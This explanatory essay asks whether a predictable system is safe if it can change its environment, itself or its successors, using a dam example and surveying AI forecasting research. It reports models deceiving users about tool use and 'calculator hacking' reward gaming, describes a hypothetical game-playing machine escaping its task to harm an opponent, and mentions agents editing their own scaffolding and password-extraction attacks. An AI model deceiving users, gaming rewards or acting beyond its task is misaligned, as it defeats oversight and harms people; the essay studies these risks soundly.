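# Is a predictable system safe if it can change its environment, itself or its successors?

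## The question and a worked example

Predictability and safety are different properties of a machine. A machine is predictable to the extent that someone can say in advance what it will do or bring about. It is safe if people can accept the risk that remains when they use it or live near it. A highly predictable machine can still be lethal. A train that arrives at 8:14 every day will kill anyone standing on the rails, but people still live next to railways because they know where the tracks run and have built fences and crossings. Even a breakdown can be predictable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a set of definitions for autonomous systems, separates predictability from reliability for this reason. A car that never starts below freezing is unreliable, but its owner knows when it will fail and can plan for it.

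Such cases suggest that people can plan around a dangerous technology if they know what it will do. This is plausible for trains, but less obviously right for a system that can change what those plans relied on, such as its surroundings, its own rules or its successor. Software that acts on its own has made the question practical, but a dam is an easier example to start with.

### A dam above a town

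In this example, a dam stands above a small town. An automatic controller reads the height of the water in the reservoir and moves a gate in the spillway, the passage for surplus water. The owner has published the controller's rule, which is to release at most 600 cubic metres a second when the water passes 100 metres. The river channel through the town can carry 800 cubic metres a second before it overflows.

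Six hundred cubic metres of water weigh about 600 tonnes. If the channel is 50 metres wide and the released water runs 3 metres deep, it moves at 4 metres a second (600 divided by 150), much faster than anyone can swim, and would kill anyone standing in the channel.

The town can live with this because its people can build on both numbers in the rule. Since 600 is less than 800, the banks will hold the largest release with 200 to spare, and houses can stand beside the channel as long as nobody puts one in it. Since releases of this size begin at 100 metres, the town can set a siren to sound at 99, while anyone in the riverbed still has time to climb out. A fence keeps most people from going down there at all. Nobody needs to know when the next storm will come. (The example leaves aside floods so large that water would come over the dam itself.)

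Public rules for reservoirs are ordinary. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, prescribes flood-control regulations even for certain reservoirs that other agencies or private companies built or operate, under a federal rule reproduced on FindLaw.

### Hazard, risk, barrier and safety

The *system* in this example is the controller, together with the gauge it reads and the gate it moves. Its *environment* is everything outside it that affects its inputs or the results of its actions: the rain, the reservoir, the river, the townspeople, the fence and the siren. The fence and the siren are protective measures, and a system that can change its environment may be able to change them too.

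The standard source for the remaining terms is *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) for people who write safety standards. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, which here is the rush of water. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the probability depends partly on whether anyone is exposed to the hazard and can get away from it. A *barrier* is any measure that prevents a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm. The banks, the fence and the siren are all barriers. The guide's own term, "protective measure", also covers removing the hazard by redesign. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the barriers are in place, such as the risk that a child gets through the fence on a day when the siren has a flat battery.

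Some invented figures show how much risk can fall while the hazard stays the same. Suppose the controller makes ten large releases a year and, with no fence or siren, each has a one-in-ten chance of killing somebody. The town should then expect one death a year. If the barriers cut the chance to one in ten thousand per release, the town should expect one death in a thousand years, even though the water is just as deadly.

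ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. They note that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which they call a misunderstanding because every product carries some risk. What counts as tolerable depends on society's current values and on a balance between absolute safety and what people can achieve at reasonable cost, so it can change when better protection becomes affordable. Regulators set specific limits for such risks. For example, a text in the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) classes land that a dam project would flood as non-hazardous if, among other tests, the water is at most two feet deep and stays no longer than three hours in urban areas.

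The guide describes being safe as being protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. This definition already includes foresight, which may be one reason people so easily confuse knowing about a danger with being safe from it.

Cleveland Dam, on the Capilano River in North Vancouver, had an automatic gate that routinely rose and fell to hold the lake or the river steady. No alarm warned the public when it moved. On 1 October 2020 the gate dropped unexpectedly. According to the case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*, the flow rose from 50 to 325 cubic metres a second, little more than half the imaginary dam's maximum, and the river rose from 1.8 to 4 metres. The water swept at least five people downstream and killed two of them, a father and his son. The dam's owner, Metro Vancouver, named human error in programming the gate's control system as the clearest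 contributing factor.

The forecast was wrong that day because the controller did something its owner did not expect. But the owner had known about this kind of danger for nineteen years, since the gate lowered unexpectedly in 2001 and trapped four fishermen. After another unexpected release in 2002, the owner added gauges, internal alarms and signs, but decided against a public warning system because of technical difficulties. Public alarms, new fencing and an emergency override for the gate came after the deaths. Because the forecast failed, the accident does not test whether a correct forecast would have been enough. It is good evidence for the narrower claim that an owner's general knowledge of a hazard does little to protect a person in the riverbed who gets no warning.

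### Three powers

The controller in the example has so far been a fixed thing in a fixed place. Now give it three powers.

- **It changes its environment.** Its releases reshape the river, so that the channel may come to carry more than 800 or less. This takes no exotic technology: USACE's *EP 1165-2-1*, a pamphlet of the US Army Corps of Engineers, warns that artificially enlarged channels drift towards a larger or smaller size, sometimes imperceptibly and sometimes in a single flood.
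- **It modifies itself.** It retunes its own rule in the light of past storms, and the 100 and the 600 become numbers that it can revise.
- **It shapes its successor.** When the controller wears out, the owner builds the next one to a specification that the old one has produced.

On the day the owner switches the controller on, the published rule describes it correctly in all three cases, but the townspeople will live below the dam for decades.

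### From a written rule to an AI agent

A real dam controller might have one of these powers. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can have all of them, and unlike the controller, they follow a rule that nobody wrote.

An engineer who wants to know the controller's largest release can open the program and find the number 600. An AI *model* is also a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, but most models today acquire their behaviour by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The model consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the model and, when the model makes mistakes, adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Developers choose the examples, the layout of the units and the measure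 of success, but they do not write down the patterns that the model ends up using.

Suppose the dam's owner had trained a controller in this way, on the records of thousands of storms. It might run the gate better than the written rule. But it would be a very long list of numbers, and 600 might not be among them, so the owner would have to test or analyse the controller to find its largest release. For the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, Bengio and colleagues report that even developers often struggle to predict how the models will behave, and that tests before deployment do not reliably show what happens afterwards. How far anyone can predict such a system, and exactly what that means, is a separate subject.

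A model by itself only produces outputs. Developers turn it into a usable *system* by adding other components. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built around models, with a chat window, filters and access to the web. An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and acting on its environment, with little or no human oversight. A user might ask one to find a flight and buy the ticket, or to repair a fault in a company's software. The code that connects the model to its tools and memory is called *scaffolding*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the deployment and autonomy of agents rose sharply during 2025 and continued to rise into early 2026, while ways of governing them were only beginning to emerge.

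An agent can acquire the three powers in fairly ordinary ways. It changes its environment whenever it creates a file, buys something or edits a web page, and it or another agent may later read what it left there. It can also change itself while its weights stay the same. Many agents store notes that they consult in later tasks, so what an agent writes today affects what it does next week. An agent that writes software could also edit its own scaffolding, if its owner gives it access to that code.

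As for successors, developers already train models on the output of other models through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning produced by its large model R1. People ran that process and chose its aims, and R1 only supplied training data. But developers have also built agents for software engineering and research, which make up most of the work of creating a new model, so an agent that does enough of this work helps shape its successor.

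An agent's abilities and the access people give it determine which of these powers it has. An agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access and few file permissions, has much less power to change its environment than one with a browser and a credit card. The sandbox is a barrier in the same sense as the fence by the river.

### What would count as an answer

More exactly, the question is whether people who know in advance what dangerous things a system will do can keep the residual risk acceptable for as long as the system runs. Three answers are worth considering.

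Predictability alone does not make a system safe. If the dam lost its fence and siren but kept the same rule, somebody would eventually drown in a perfectly predictable flood. People who find predictability reassuring presumably mean something weaker, that people *can* deal with a danger they know about. Whether they will depends on the people, the time they have and the barriers they build.

A more careful answer is that a predictable system is safe under stated conditions, which make those assumptions explicit. The dam without its three powers seems to be such a case, and the five natural conditions can be written as the premises of an argument. For this answer to be useful, people must be able to check the conditions without waiting to see whether anyone gets hurt. A town can't rely on a condition such as "nothing undermines the barriers" if it has no way to find out whether that is true.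 The conditions must also hold for as long as the system operates. The ISO/IEC guide requires at least as much for ordinary products, covering their risks from design through use and maintenance to disposal.

The remaining possibility is that predictability is merely helpful. On this view, a good forecast makes it easier to build good barriers, but for some systems nobody can specify conditions that are both sufficient for safety and possible to check. This could be right for agents that can change their environment, themselves and their successors, but wrong for dams, so the answer may differ between systems.

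Much of the existing writing is about a related question, whether safety *requires* predictability. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) concludes that because people cannot fully predict advanced AI, they can never make it 100 per cent safe, though they can make it safer with the predictions they do have. No dam is 100 per cent safe either. Even if the paper is correct, its conclusion leaves open what people gain when they can predict a system.

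Researchers from Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere come closer in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They call predictability an essential precondition for safety and control, and they recommend running a system only in conditions where it is "predictably safe", meaning that people can confidently expect a low risk of a bad incident. If people can predict that over the whole life of the system, the question of its safety is settled. But the town knows much less than that about its dam. The townspeople can predict what the controller will do, but to predict that nobody will drown they also need the fence, the siren and a channel that still carries 800.

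## What it means to predict a system

Someone who has read the dam's published rule and can see the water gauge knows when the next large release will begin. A visitor without that information can't predict it. The dam is the same for both, so its predictability must depend partly on who is predicting and what they know.

Whether a system can be predicted also depends on the predictor's time and computing power. An engineer with a week and a fast computer can work out how the river will behave after a storm, but could not do so in an hour with a pencil. The horizon, or how far ahead the forecast reaches, matters too. The release in the next hour follows from the water level now, but the release on this date next year depends on weather that nobody can foresee. A vague forecast is often easier than a detailed one. With good records, the engineer may be able to predict that there will be about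 ten large releases next year without being able to name the date of any of them.

*Predictability* is how well a given predictor, with given information and resources, can say in advance what a system will do or bring about. A claim that a system is predictable is incomplete unless it specifies the predictor, how far ahead the predictions reach and how detailed they are.

### A formula for unpredictability

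In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues express this idea mathematically. They define the unpredictability Q of a system in use as the lowest expected loss that any predictor in a limited family can reach:

> Q = min over p̂ in F(b) of E[ S( p̂(Vₜ₊ₕ | Hₜ), v ) ]

The symbols are easiest to read from the inside out.

- Hₜ is the history up to the present time t: the tasks, systems and users so far, what the systems produced, and how well it turned out.
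- Vₜ₊ₕ is the *validity* of the result at a later time, which means how good it is by some chosen measure, such as correctness or safety. The h is the horizon.
- p̂ is a predictor. Given the history, it assigns a probability to each value that V might take.
- v is the value that V actually takes.
- S is the penalty for a bad forecast. It should be a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that forecasters keep lowest on average by stating the true probabilities.
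- E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by its probability.
- F(b) is the family of predictors that are possible on a budget b, which can limit computing power, memory, time or data. "Min" selects the best of them.

A common choice for S is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a visitor to the town forecasts every morning whether the gate will make a large release that day, and this event replaces V. If there are ten large releases a year, each on a different day, the chance on any one day is 10 in 365, or about 2.7 per cent. A visitor who knows only this figure and forecasts it every morning has an average loss of 0.0266. An engineer who also knows how much water will flow in that day can apply the rule and get a loss of zero.

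The example also shows that a predictor can have a very good average score and still miss every instance of a rare danger. A visitor who said "no release" every morning would have an average loss of 0.0274, almost as good as 0.0266, but would be wrong only on the ten days when a release could kill somebody.

Some unpredictability remains however much computing power the forecaster has. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the best possible forecast is 0.7, and even that forecast has an average Brier score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²).

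For safety, the most important feature of the formula is that Q is zero both for a system that always gives the best possible result and for one that always gives the worst. In either case, a predictor that always expects that result is never wrong. By this measure, a gate that drowned somebody at every release would be as predictable as one that never hurt anyone. Zhou and colleagues point this out, and for this reason they want developers to balance low unpredictability against high expected validity. The more accurate system is not always the more predictable one. In a competition for agents that solve navigation tasks, an entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much harder to predict, and they suggest that some users might reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

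### The validity envelope

Their main illustration uses six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. All six have the same average performance, 62.5 per cent, over roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. Car A does well on straight roads and badly on winding ones, so a simple curve based only on windingness predicts its results quite well. A simple curve based only on fog does the same for car B. Predicting C and D requires both inputs, and no simple function of the two seems to work for E and F.

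A buyer who saw only the average would have no reason to prefer either car. But the owner of car A can leave it in the garage when the road is winding, while the owner of car F cannot predict when it will drive well. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions under which a system will predictably work its *validity envelope*. More exactly, it is the largest part of the range of conditions in which the expected validity is at least ω and the predictor's expected loss is at most σ, where the user chooses ω and σ.

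They also report an experiment on GPT-3, an early language model, in which researchers trained a small separate program to estimate how likely the model was to convert messy data into a standard format correctly. By withholding the tasks to which this program gave less than a 1 per cent chance of success, the researchers avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers, without improving the model itself.

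Predictability probably helps most by making an unreliable system usable where it works. However, ω and σ both limit averages. An envelope with an expected validity of 99.9 per cent still allows a thousand failures in a million journeys, and the definition does not limit how severe each failure is.

### Acts and outcomes

Q concerns how good the result is. This can be easy to predict when the behaviour is not, and vice versa. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns every item to the same class. Its output is easy to predict, but predicting when it will be wrong requires knowing each item's correct class, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve.

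Chess provides the opposite case. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. An ordinary player therefore cannot predict the moves, but can be very confident of losing. Contributors to Arbital, the website where Yudkowsky published this, use the term *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for when people become less sure of a program's actions and surer of their final result.

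Uncertainty about Deep Blue's moves differs from uncertainty about a random process. A program that chose its moves at random would also surprise its opponent at every turn, but a competent player would expect to beat it. Players expect to lose to Deep Blue because they also know that it aims to win and is good at winning.

Such a forecast covers only what the system is aiming for. A chess player who expects to lose can't say how long the game will last or which pieces will be left at the end. In chess these details hurt nobody, but elsewhere most of the danger may lie in what the forecast leaves out. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that there are endless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most are unsafe or have harmful side effects. If a very capable dam controller's only aim were to keep the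 lake at 99 metres, everyone could predict the lake's level, but the controller might release water at any hour and in any amount.

People can sometimes be safe without predicting a system's moves or their side effects. A novice playing against a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board but, as Yudkowsky says, knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. The novice can play safely without predicting any particular move, knowing only that the program is limited to legal moves and that none of them can do harm. Similarly, a fence protects people from every release of water that stays within the banks, whether or not they foresaw it.

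Yudkowsky adds a caveat with a fanciful example. He imagines a machine that plays noughts and crosses, which no intelligence can win against a careful opponent. The machine turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch the opponent in the face. Every game and every computer is part of the real world, so a machine playing a game is not necessarily limited to the game's moves. An AI agent with a browser and a credit card already has the access this machine needed a radio to get. Anyone who relies on a system's limited reach has to know every way it can affect the world outside its task, and an agent on a company's network has many more of these than a chess program on an isolated computer.

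### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy argues by contradiction that nobody can predict a machine more intelligent than people. He reasons that anyone who could predict it would be as intelligent as it is, just as anyone who could predict a chess computer's moves could play as well as it does.

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person.
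2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But no person is as smart as the superintelligence, by definition. So the supposition is false.

The step from 1 to 2 requires the prediction to arrive in time. Suppose somebody takes a year to work out what the machine would do in a second. They could not do the machine's job and would not be its equal in any ordinary sense. Their prediction could still be useful if the machine's owners made the machine wait for it, or had the situation worked through before the machine faced it. A machine could therefore meet the definition of superintelligence even if someone could slowly predict what it would do.

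People can also predict a system that is smarter than they are if they have better equipment. If a chess program has no random element, someone with a second copy can predict its next move by giving the copy the same position, without getting any better at chess. The owner and the copy together are as smart as the program, but step 4 compares the system with people, not with people who have computers. The method has a serious drawback, because the overseers of a dangerous system would have to run a second dangerous system to predict the first.

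In the formula's terms, the proof fixes the family of predictors as unaided people thinking at their usual speed, and the level of detail as individual decisions. It does not rule out forecasts of outcomes, and Yampolskiy does not claim that it does. He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently". He accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance, and that people can often predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without predicting its intermediate steps, just as they can predict physical processes without following each atom.

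He also quotes writers who think much would remain predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that people could foresee much about a world run by superintelligences from the values their makers gave them. Michael Nielsen suggests starting with what the laws of physics rule out. Nielsen's suggestion is more useful to anyone building barriers, since a barrier depends mainly on knowing what a system cannot do.

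Even an exclusion of this kind is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. Yudkowsky imagines showing people of the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. They would understand cooling a house with river water, but they would not recognise the sketch as a solution because they lack the physics that explains why it works. Overseers might likewise fail to recognise a superintelligence's solutions, and more time or faster computers would not help them much if they were missing a relevant fact. This worry is weaker than an impossibility proof, but it applies to outcomes as well as acts and seems to be the better reason for caution.

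### Snapshot and whole-course predictability

Predictability also depends on how long a forecast has to hold. *Snapshot predictability* is how well people can predict a system as it is now, in the conditions in which they studied it. *Whole-course predictability* is how well they can predict it over its full period of operation, including every change to the system, its environment and its successors. The dam's published rule provides snapshot predictability, but people who buy houses by the river need whole-course predictability.

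The general formula can express both, because its history and horizon can include systems, users and tasks that change. But Zhou and colleagues define the validity envelope using a simpler version, for a system without memory whose mix of tasks and users does not change over time. The envelope therefore describes the system and its surroundings at one point in time. Car A's envelope of straight roads will be correct in ten years only if the car's software, the roads and the other drivers are still roughly what they were during the tests.

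A small yearly chance of error becomes a large one over decades. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an event that makes the town's forecast wrong. The forecast is 99 per cent reliable for the coming year, but the chance that it stays correct for fifty years is only about 60 per cent (0.99 to the power of 50).

A distant outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the next step. Deep Blue's opponent could predict how the game would end better than he could predict the program's next move, because the program pursued the same goal throughout. To make this kind of forecast about a system that can revise its own goals, we would first have to predict the revisions.

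### Forecasting whether a model will succeed

Nearly all the evidence about AI models concerns snapshots. Some of it is encouraging, even on the most detailed question, whether a model will succeed at a particular task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method that rates the demands of each task and the abilities of each model on the same general scales. According to the paper, a predictor that uses these demand levels has high predictive power for individual unseen tasks, including tasks from new benchmarks.

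Researchers can also make predictions from a model's internal activity. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses linear probes, very simple programs that read this activity before the model has produced any output and estimate from it alone the model's chance of success. The difficulty they detect is specific to the model and differs systematically from what people find difficult. Zhou and colleagues report that people's ratings of difficulty do still track the performance of language models. In practice, though, people make poor use of their sense of difficulty when they try to spot a model's errors.

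Asking the model is less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 coding tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident. The overconfidence seemed to shrink across successive Claude models, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for this experiment, because a model that reasons first can solve the task before it gives its estimate.

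*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) also found that models' ratings of their own skill were comparatively unreliable, and that performance varied greatly even between tasks on the same dataset. But the models were more accurate when they gave more extreme probabilities, so a user could still tell which answers to ignore. Planners can use a signal like that, just as they can use a water gauge that always reads two metres too high to set off a siren at the right moment, once they know about the error.

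### Systematic and erratic failures

A forecaster also wants to know whether a model fails in the same way each time. Suppose the dam's controller should release 600 cubic metres a second. One faulty controller always releases 900. Another releases 300 or 900 at random, averaging 600. Both miss the target by 300 every time, but the first error is systematic and the second is erratic.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) quantify this distinction in *The Hot Mess of AI* using the standard statistical identity that error equals bias squared plus variance. Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance is the spread around the average. They define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. This share is 0 for the controller that always releases 900 and 1 for the controller that alternates at random.

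Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, on repairs to real software and on questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more erratic their failures became. The extra time that hard questions take does not fully explain this, because among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were markedly more erratic than the shorter ones, although about as accurate on average.

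Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more erratic on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

They expect that capable AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that steady pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. Their measurements support this only for the kind of task they tested. Bias, or systematic error, is defined only where there is a known right answer, and they believe their tasks had no serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. With such a mismatch, they worry that systematic error would come to dominate as models improve.

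An erratic failure is easier to plan for if somebody knows its limits. Banks that can hold 900 protect the town from both faulty controllers, although with the second the town can't predict the date of the flood. Erratic failures are worse when their range is unknown, or when people had hoped to cancel them out by averaging. Hägele and colleagues showed that averaging many answers to the same question reduces the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but they note that this is impractical for a system that acts in the world, because usually nobody can reset the world for a second attempt.

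### Rates of misbehaviour after release

Developers may be able to forecast how often a model will fail even if single failures are hard to foresee. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, reports the most direct test so far. The team took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. They then measured how often the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, and compared these rates with the rates after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and four GPT-5-series models. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates.

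Over 60 comparisons, the correlation between the forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. These are good results, but a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common and which are rare. A harder test is to compare the simulation with the guess that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one, and overall the simulation did not beat that guess. It did have the lower error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which is when a forecast is most needed.

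The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment. They say tools are particularly difficult to simulate because a tool's output can depend on the state of the world outside the conversation.

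They also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a model was in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI updated the standing instructions to its models during these periods, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. The cause may not matter much to someone who relies on the forecast, because the rate changed while the model kept the same name, and even an accurate measurement would have gone out of date.

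### Very rare harms

Counting works only for behavior that happens often enough to show up in a test. If one request in a hundred million leads a model to give dangerous help, a test with a million requests will probably contain no such case, while ten billion requests from the public will contain about a hundred. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) observes that simulated traffic cannot resolve events that are rare enough, although OpenAI presents simulating more traffic as the way to widen coverage.

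*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting harms that no test has yet produced. A model that refuses a request once may comply on the thousandth attempt, so each request has a probability p of producing the harmful behaviour, even if nobody has seen it happen. The method has four steps.

1. Measure p for every request in a test set.
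2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that these points should lie roughly on a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of requests expected after release. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst request.

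For their main experiment, they generated up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each of four Claude models, they made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the truth, as were 86 per cent of those made from 900 requests for sets of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

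Jones and colleagues also showed that the total risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous. For example, if a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 per cent.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success. Its forecasts, made from 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 requests, closely matched the risk in the other 70 per cent. However, they extrapolated only to a set little more than twice as large.

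Both results depend on the test requests being a fair sample of the later ones. Jones and colleagues say they did not study shifts in what users ask, or attackers who adapt to the model. The forecasts can fail even without an adaptive attacker. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the straight-line method to real requests marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested.

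They explain this by splitting the forecast's error into parts. One is noise from the choice of test requests, which usually raises the forecast. Another comes from the true curve not being straight, which can raise or lower the forecast. The most dangerous part appears when the test set is missing a rare kind of request, because the line then describes only the ordinary requests and the forecast is too low. If a model's behaviour on common requests carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common ones can do better.

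Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose to change the model. During further training, they repeatedly use a small set of inputs to forecast the model's worst failures on a large set, and adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate. In one experiment, users tried to trick a small language model into revealing a password it was supposed to keep secret. The training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. So far they have tried this only on models much smaller than the leading ones.

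A safeguard in the training allowed only adjustments that would lower a risk score. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed it and kept the same division between small and large sets throughout, the model still became easier to predict, with the squared error of the forecast falling from 2.9 to 0.33. But the model also became more dangerous, as its highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

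## The argument that a known danger can be planned around

Being able to forecast the password leaks did not make Schwarzer and Niekum's model safer. But it could have helped the model's owners, who might have given the model a password that opened nothing. If predictability leads to safety, it does so because people act on the forecast.

Several writers come close to this argument, but none seems to state all of it. The version reconstructed here, called the *planning argument*, has five premises.

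1. *Foresight.* People know the system's dangerous behaviour in advance.
2. *Means.* They have time to build an effective barrier, and they can afford it.
3. *Action.* Those who can build the barrier, or decline to run the system, do so.
4. *Independence.* The system does not weaken the barrier or get around it.
5. *Constancy.* The forecast and the barrier remain valid for as long as the system runs.

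The conclusion is that the residual risk stays acceptable for as long as the system runs.

### Whether the conclusion follows

If all five premises are true of the dam, the conclusion follows. The townspeople know about the releases, can afford a fence and a siren that work, and put them up, so the remaining risk is acceptable on the first day. It could become unacceptable later only if the releases or the protection changed. Independence rules out a controller that defeats the fence, and constancy rules out every other cause of change, such as rust or a shrinking river channel.

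The conclusion follows only if the premises are read strictly. Foresight has to cover every serious danger, because nobody builds a barrier against a danger they did not foresee. The barriers also have to be effective as a group, since many small residual risks can add up to a large one.

Constancy, read broadly, already includes independence, since a barrier that the system has got around is no longer valid. Listing the two separately is still useful because people check them differently. An inspector can measure how fast a fence rusts, but there may be no such rate to measure when a system acts on the fence.

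The weaker claim that people *can* make a predictable system safe doesn't need the action premise, which makes it easier to defend but much less useful. The owner of Cleveland Dam could presumably have installed public alarms before 2020, since it did so afterwards, but being able to install them didn't protect the people in the river.

### What a forecast allows people to do

The argument is strongest when it allows for several kinds of precaution, each of which requires different knowledge. A town needs to know where the water will go to keep houses away from it, how large the largest release will be to build banks, and when the water will come to clear the riverbed. An insurer needs to know how often accidents happen and what they cost, but not where or when a particular one will occur. If the gate wrecks a £20,000 footbridge about once in fifty years, a premium of £400 a year covers the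 expected loss, though insurance does nothing for someone who drowns. People can also refuse to switch the system on, and for that they only need to know that the danger is too great.

Separating, shielding, scheduling, insuring and refusing therefore require different forecasts, and people who lack one forecast may have another. The option of refusing makes the argument look almost unbeatable, because it seems to be available when everything else fails. If no fence is good enough, the owner can choose not to install the controller.

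The argument also works without settling what a machine should value. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) complain that most papers on machine ethics do little more than argue about which school of ethics to build into machines, such as Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish ethics. A fence doesn't require that choice, because a Kantian and a utilitarian can agree to keep children out of the riverbed, and the fence will do so whatever goal the controller has. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* contains a related idea, that an AI need not care about the same long-term outcomes as people if its motives together produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Unlike the planning argument, which relies on things outside the system, that proposal still relies on the system's motives.

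People still have to agree on how much risk to accept and who should live with it. But regulators already settle such questions for dams and railways without a complete theory of ethics.

Predictable rules have a similar appeal in law. Courts follow precedent even when a judge could think of a better rule. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that people can write contracts only if they know how courts will enforce them. On this view, the law doesn't have to make society as good as possible, as long as citizens can rely on it to make their own plans. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want algorithms that take over social functions to be predictable in the same way to the people those algorithms govern.

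### Who comes near the argument

Bostrom and Yudkowsky list predictability alongside responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility and a tendency not to make innocent victims "scream with helpless frustration", and say the list is incomplete. They do not conclude that a predictable algorithm is safe.

The planning argument resembles ordinary engineering. Nuclear reactor designers imagine valves failing, computers failing and the core heating up, and they design the reactor so that none of these causes a catastrophe. But this protects people only from dangers that somebody imagined. Toaster designers, for example, think about bread, and if someone puts cloth in the toaster, the cloth may catch fire.

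Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect this method to fail for a general AI that works in situations nobody has imagined. They think the AI's particular actions may be unpredictable "apart from its safety", even if the programmers do everything right, so they would try to verify what it aims to do. They compare its maker to an engineer who doesn't know whether his aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but who assures everyone that the design is very safe. They admit this is awkward to tell the public, but find it hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give.

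Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think people cannot learn what a system is trying to do without predicting it. In an essay for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, they call prediction a more fundamental problem than alignment, the problem of building AI whose values agree with ours. They begin with a *target set* of outcomes people would accept, such as all those in which humanity survives. To ensure that a system is safe, people must be able to predict whether its behaviour tends to lead to outcomes in that set, but they need not predict every output.

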